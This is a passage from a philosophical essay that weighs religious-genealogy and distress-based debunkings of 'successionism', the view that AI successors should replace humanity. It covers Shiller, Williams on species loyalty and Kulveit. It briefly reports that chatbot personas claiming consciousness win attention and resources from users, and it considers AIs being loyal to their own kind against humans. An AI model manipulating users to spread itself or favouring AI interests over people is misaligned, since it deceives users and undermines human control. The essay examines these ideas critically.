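Kulveit also quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that our only real choice is whether to speed up the AI revolution or let somebody else start it. Their conclusion sounds like destiny, but it rests on an ordinary claim about competition, that if one group holds back, another will go ahead. That may be true for a single company but not if all the major governments act together.

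An essay in The Immanent Frame argues that Silicon Valley's "techno-religion" lets its leaders present their power as "eternal verities". The essay recommends asking whether people could have developed a technology differently, which is a good question for a historian even if religion is irrelevant.

Kulveit compares successionists with a different set of predecessors, genocidal ideologies such as communism and fascism. He says that basically all such ideologies have treated their victory as inevitable, and that we should immediately be sceptical of anyone who claims to understand the "arc of history". This pattern is weak evidence that a particular claim of inevitability is false, because many harmless people have made such claims too, such as anyone who predicted in 1900 that telephones would reach every town. Kulveit's examples are a better warning about what people do with such beliefs,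 since someone who thinks an outcome is coming anyway can more easily excuse the harm done on the way to it.

The religious origins of the inevitability argument give people a reason to replace "inevitable" with "likely". A better reason is that governments have held back a technology before, through the agreement to protect the ozone layer.

### Value without a final age

The clearest secular version of the value argument is in Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*. Shiller argues that if we can give future generations a much better world with a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. Since we will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, Shiller concludes that we should "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to beings with better lives.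 The argument doesn't appeal to God, a direction in history or an inevitable perfect age.

A genealogy might still apply to the standpoint from which someone compares whole futures, which Moynihan thinks resembles that of monotheism's all-knowing judge. He also traces the wish to fill the universe with conscious life to an older belief that God had already filled it. After astronomers found no sign of other minds, what people had assumed to be a fact became a goal. Williams similarly calls the "Ideal Observer" a "slimmed-down surrogate of the Christian God". Some utilitarians use this imaginary being, which knows about all suffering and gives all of it equal weight, to correct our biases.

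If Moynihan and Williams are right, the value argument descends partly from monotheism, though not from eschatology. But we can also argue for impartiality without imagining an observer, by asking what would make one person's pain matter more than another's. Williams allows that utilitarians may be able to explain their model without religion, and he relies on other objections. He argues that if we really felt all the world's suffering as vividly as our own, it would be an unendurable nightmare, and we would annihilate the planet if we could. This objection works against an observer who registers only suffering, but Dan Faggella's argument for a worthy successor counts flourishing too. And impartiality doesn't require feeling other people's pain, since a doctor can rank patients by need without doing so.

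The ordinary objections to the value argument are more useful. *Eigenism* (2026) connects replacement with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a life worth 100 units of well-being, a trillion units in all. Two trillion digital minds with lives worth one unit each would have two trillion units. Anyone who cares only about the total must prefer the second world, although every life in it is barely worth living.

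*Eigenism* proposes giving the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. A billion interchangeable AIs would then count for much less than they would in a simple headcount. But the same rule seems to give less weight to a person whose talents are common, which most people would find unacceptable. Shiller's version also avoids the objection about totals, because its goal is better lives and not just more of them.

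A better reply to Shiller is that the loss would not be small. Even if nobody died early and people merely stopped having children, everyone who wanted descendants would lose something important. Shiller can answer that a large enough gain would outweigh this loss, and the dispute then depends on what we owe to people who already exist. The Ideal Observer's resemblance to God does not help settle it.

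### Artificial offspring and the image of God

The argument from descent, which holds that AIs would be our children and should take our place, also has a secular defence. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that our lives have meaning partly because we expect others to live after us. He calls these future generations a "collective afterlife", without implying that souls survive. Danaher argues that artificial offspring could plausibly provide such an afterlife and so make our own lives more meaningful.

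Danaher's argument gives people a reason to create artificial offspring, but not to make way for them. It also concerns humanlike lives, whereas Faggella hopes for a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". Such a being might take no more interest in our unfinished work than we take in a rat's.

In the argument that people should give way to their machines as parents do to their children, the obvious religious element is Hans Moravec's phrase "image and likeness", from Genesis. But in Genesis God keeps authority over the creatures made in God's image. Someone who took the lesson from Genesis would expect people to stay in charge of their machines, so the advice to give way must have another source. The argument's religious descent adds nothing to the ordinary objection that being someone's parent does not oblige you to disappear.

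### The religious history of human dignity

Many opponents of succession appeal to human dignity, the sanctity of life or the special standing of our species, and these ideas have religious histories too. Williams describes a Renaissance tradition, begun by Petrarch, of writing about the excellence of human beings. One Christian argument in this tradition was that God's choice to become human shows our superiority. Some of the tradition's arguments are older than Christianity. Plato presents the philosopher Protagoras as teaching that reason makes up for our lack of natural defences.

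The fear of AI may also have religious origins. Moynihan thinks the idea of existential risk is especially likely to fill gaps left by the broken promises of older religions, though he insists that the risks are real. *The Singularity Has Already Happened*, in First Things, traces both transhumanist promises and "the current AI panic" to Christian ideas about time.

A critic who dismisses successionism because it descends from religion must explain why human dignity should be treated differently. The religious ancestry of human dignity, visible in the American Declaration of Independence, is easier to document than that of today's accelerationists.

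Applying the test evenly would help the successionists. If religious descent discredited both the duty to help the universe along and the special standing of human beings, Shiller's argument would survive, because it uses neither, and it would lose one of its main obstacles. Some objections would remain, because killing people, or taking control of their future without their consent, wrongs them whatever their species.

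The critic could instead say that religious descent discredits neither side. That is consistent, but it means giving up the genealogical objection to successionism.

Debunking only one side requires a relevant difference between the two, and one proposed difference is that human dignity has good secular support. The Catholic Church itself now makes part of its case in terms that unbelievers can share. According to National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, which discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, describes humanity's task in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity. An unbeliever can add that people suffer, make plans and can refuse consent, which are good reasons to protect everyone now alive. But an AI that could suffer, plan and refuse consent would have the same claim to protection, so these reasons don't give the human species a special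 standing.

### Williams on loyalty to the species

Williams makes a better attempt to break the symmetry by giving up the religious claim and keeping the loyalty to human beings. He thinks the idea that human beings matter to the universe is dead, or nearly so. Anyone who concludes from this that our lives are insignificant is still assuming a cosmic standard that we fail to meet. If there is no such standard, human beings can still be more important to us. That loyalty does not depend on belief in providence, so losing the belief does not weaken it.

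Critics call a preference for human beings "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they gave reasons beyond race, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, and those reasons were false. We don't usually look for a reason to help human beings beyond their being human. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking about their abilities.

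Williams explains this as loyalty, using a story about benevolent, fair-minded aliens who have long run peaceful societies and offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle. Others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to an ethical idea that we already have but seldom need to state, because no other animal can argue with us. Williams then supposes that the aliens decide things will never improve here until we are gone. People who trust only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. He writes that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

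Williams's essay does not discuss AI, but a worthy successor would put us in much the same position as his aliens do. His reply works against the argument from cosmic direction. Opponents of succession have a reason to defend human beings even if the universe does not care about them, whereas Verdon's argument depends entirely on the belief that the universe favours intelligence.

The reply is weaker against the argument from value, because a successionist can also appeal to a human attitude. Faggella could say that he, as a human being, cares about flourishing wherever it occurs, whatever the universe is like. Williams could hardly call this inhuman, since he says that sympathy for other animals is a human disposition. But Faggella would then be setting one human attitude against another. He could try to persuade people to share his, but he could no longer tell those who stay loyal to humanity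 that they are mistaken about what is valuable.

Relying on species loyalty also has drawbacks. AIs might be loyal to their own kind, and Williams's essay would not show that they were wrong. Anyone who hopes to persuade AIs to respect human dignity needs a reason that a non-human could accept. Williams admits that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and notes that people tend to approve of such loyalty more in subordinate groups than in dominant ones. By that standard, people could appeal to species loyalty more comfortably against a superintelligence than against the AIs of 2026, which companies own and can switch off.

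Williams does not claim to have discovered a fact about value that holds whatever anyone feels. A debunker might add that evolution would have made us loyal to our own kind in any case, but as Kahane pointed out, evolutionary debunking arguments work only against claims about objective value.

People who trust neither side's intuitions still have a practical reason to delay replacing humanity. We understand consciousness and value poorly, as Kulveit notes, and replacement might be impossible to undo. If humanity survives, it can become wiser and still hand over power later. The usual reply is that waiting is dangerous too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds five speakers who argued that AI could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. But that argument supports building AI that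 helps people survive. It supports replacing them only if they could not survive even with such help.

### Kulveit's explanation from distress

Kulveit's own debunking story does not depend on religion. He argues that successionism spreads because it relieves a painful conflict, in four steps.

1. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that humans might lose control of it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Other feelings add to the strain: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side and the habit of equating technology with progress.
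2. The brain tries to reduce conflicts among its own expectations as well as between its expectations and what it perceives. Kulveit takes this from predictive processing, a theory that treats the brain as a machine for making predictions.
3. People recombine ideas that are already in circulation, and combinations that relieve the strain tend to spread whether or not they are true.
4. In one such combination, the builders of AI are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good even if AI replaces us.

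He adds that AIs may now help to spread these ideas. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win attention and resources from users, which keeps those personas in circulation. Companies counteract this when they train their models to appear harmless.

A debunking argument needs the premise that the cause of a belief does not track the truth. Explaining successionism by the comfort it gives supports this premise better than tracing it to religion does, because the belief that succession would be good could comfort an anxious engineer just as well if it were false. A Christian and an atheist can both agree that this kind of comfort is no guide to the truth. The religious genealogy needs the premise that religion is an unreliable source of beliefs about the future, which the Christian will reject.

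The causal premise is much less secure. Kulveit's evidence is mainly quotations from people such as Faggella, Sutton, Moravec and Verdon. These show that comforting ideas are available, but not that anyone believes them for comfort. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people had reason to feel guilty about an approaching superintelligence. Kulveit also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is nearly the opposite of successionism.

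Kulveit also names other beliefs that would relieve the same distress, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AI first. He says successionism is less common than these. Something besides distress must therefore explain why a few people choose it.

His account makes the testable prediction that the strain will increase as powerful AI gets closer and will be greatest among people with close social ties to those developing it. A survey could compare AI developers with equally knowledgeable people who have no stake in the technology. More support for succession among the developers would not confirm his account, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more likely to take those jobs. Researchers could get better evidence by reminding a randomly chosen half of a group of developers about the risks and seeing whether that half became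 more favourable to succession.

Successionists can reply that they never felt any distress, or that the same reasoning could explain away the fear of AI. It is flattering to think one has seen a danger that others have missed, and someone certain of doom may feel relieved of responsibility for preventing it. Successionists can also point to their reasons, such as the argument by four speakers in *Why They Disagree* that AI could carry life from Earth to places people cannot reach. But giving reasons does not prove that those reasons caused the belief, since people look for arguments to support what comforts them. Kulveit's case is weaker because Shiller, a philosopher, found such arguments convincing and published the paper in 2017, before ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed.

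Even if Kulveit is right about how successionism spreads, his account explains a group's beliefs better than any one member's. A choir's admission rule can explain why all its members sing in tune, but not how any of them learned to. Similarly, distress might explain why successionism is popular in a laboratory even if some people there reached it by careful argument. That popularity would not be evidence that the view is true, and an engineer who found the view a relief would have good reason to check the arguments again.

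Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous for reasons he lists in an appendix, and he does not claim that explaining its spread refutes it. One of his reasons is that successionists defend a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on a much bolder one, that whatever succession is likely to happen would be good. This objection applies equally to successionists who have never worried about AI.

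Kulveit begins a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, with the Xhosa cattle killing of 1856 and 1857. Many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that their dead would return, and tens of thousands starved. Colonial conquest and cattle disease had already caused great distress, so the prophecy could have spread through the mechanism Kulveit describes while also being millennialist. The same belief can therefore spread because of distress and have religious origins.

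### Idolatry and false hope

Some theologians object that successionism is idolatry or a false hope. People often combine this objection with debunking, but the two are different. A debunker argues that successionists have no good reason for their belief, while the charge of idolatry is that AI does not deserve the trust or devotion they would give it. That charge could be true even if their belief had nothing to do with religion.

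A Christian who makes this charge should be wary of the debunking argument, because if a hope is suspect when it derives from Christianity, the Christian's own hope is suspect too. Theologians more often complain that people have directed a sound hope at the wrong object.

Peters, a Lutheran theologian, welcomes much of the technology that transhumanists want but denies that it can save anyone. He argues that a longer life would only prolong original sin and that people who lived forever in computers would have an "unredeemed immortality". Faggella promises nobody immortality, so this objection does not apply directly to him. Peters's claim that intelligence does not cure sin is more relevant, and an atheist can accept a version of it, since a more intelligent being is not necessarily kinder. Peters also insists that technology is only a tool and that people must set its purposes. Successionists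 will not accept this, because they assume that AI successors could have worthwhile purposes of their own.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's charge of idolatry depends on the idea of substitution. In the passage Sherbert quotes, she says that for an idolater the image replaces the god rather than representing it. Sherbert replies that transhumanists treat machines as aids, not as gods. His reply relies on a distinction between an idol and a fetish, by which he means an object that connects people with something beyond itself. His Jewish examples include the shofar, the ram's horn that Jews blow at the New Year. He also classes brain implants and AI as fetishes.

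That defence applies better to tools than to successors. Faggella wants a successor to decide the future in our place rather than to extend human abilities. If any hope about AI fits Tirosh-Samuelson's definition of idolatry, his does.

She still has to defend the charge of idolatry, because nothing can take God's place unless there is a God. Some of her other complaints do not depend on God's existence, such as that technology companies harvest people's data and that automated systems displace human judgement. But those concern present practices, and a successor could be an idol in her sense even if companies reformed them all. An atheist might say instead that nobody should give unlimited authority to something that people have made and cannot check. Defending that claim would depend on how reliable AIs are and what people could lose by trusting them, and calling the AI an idol would not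 strengthen the defence.
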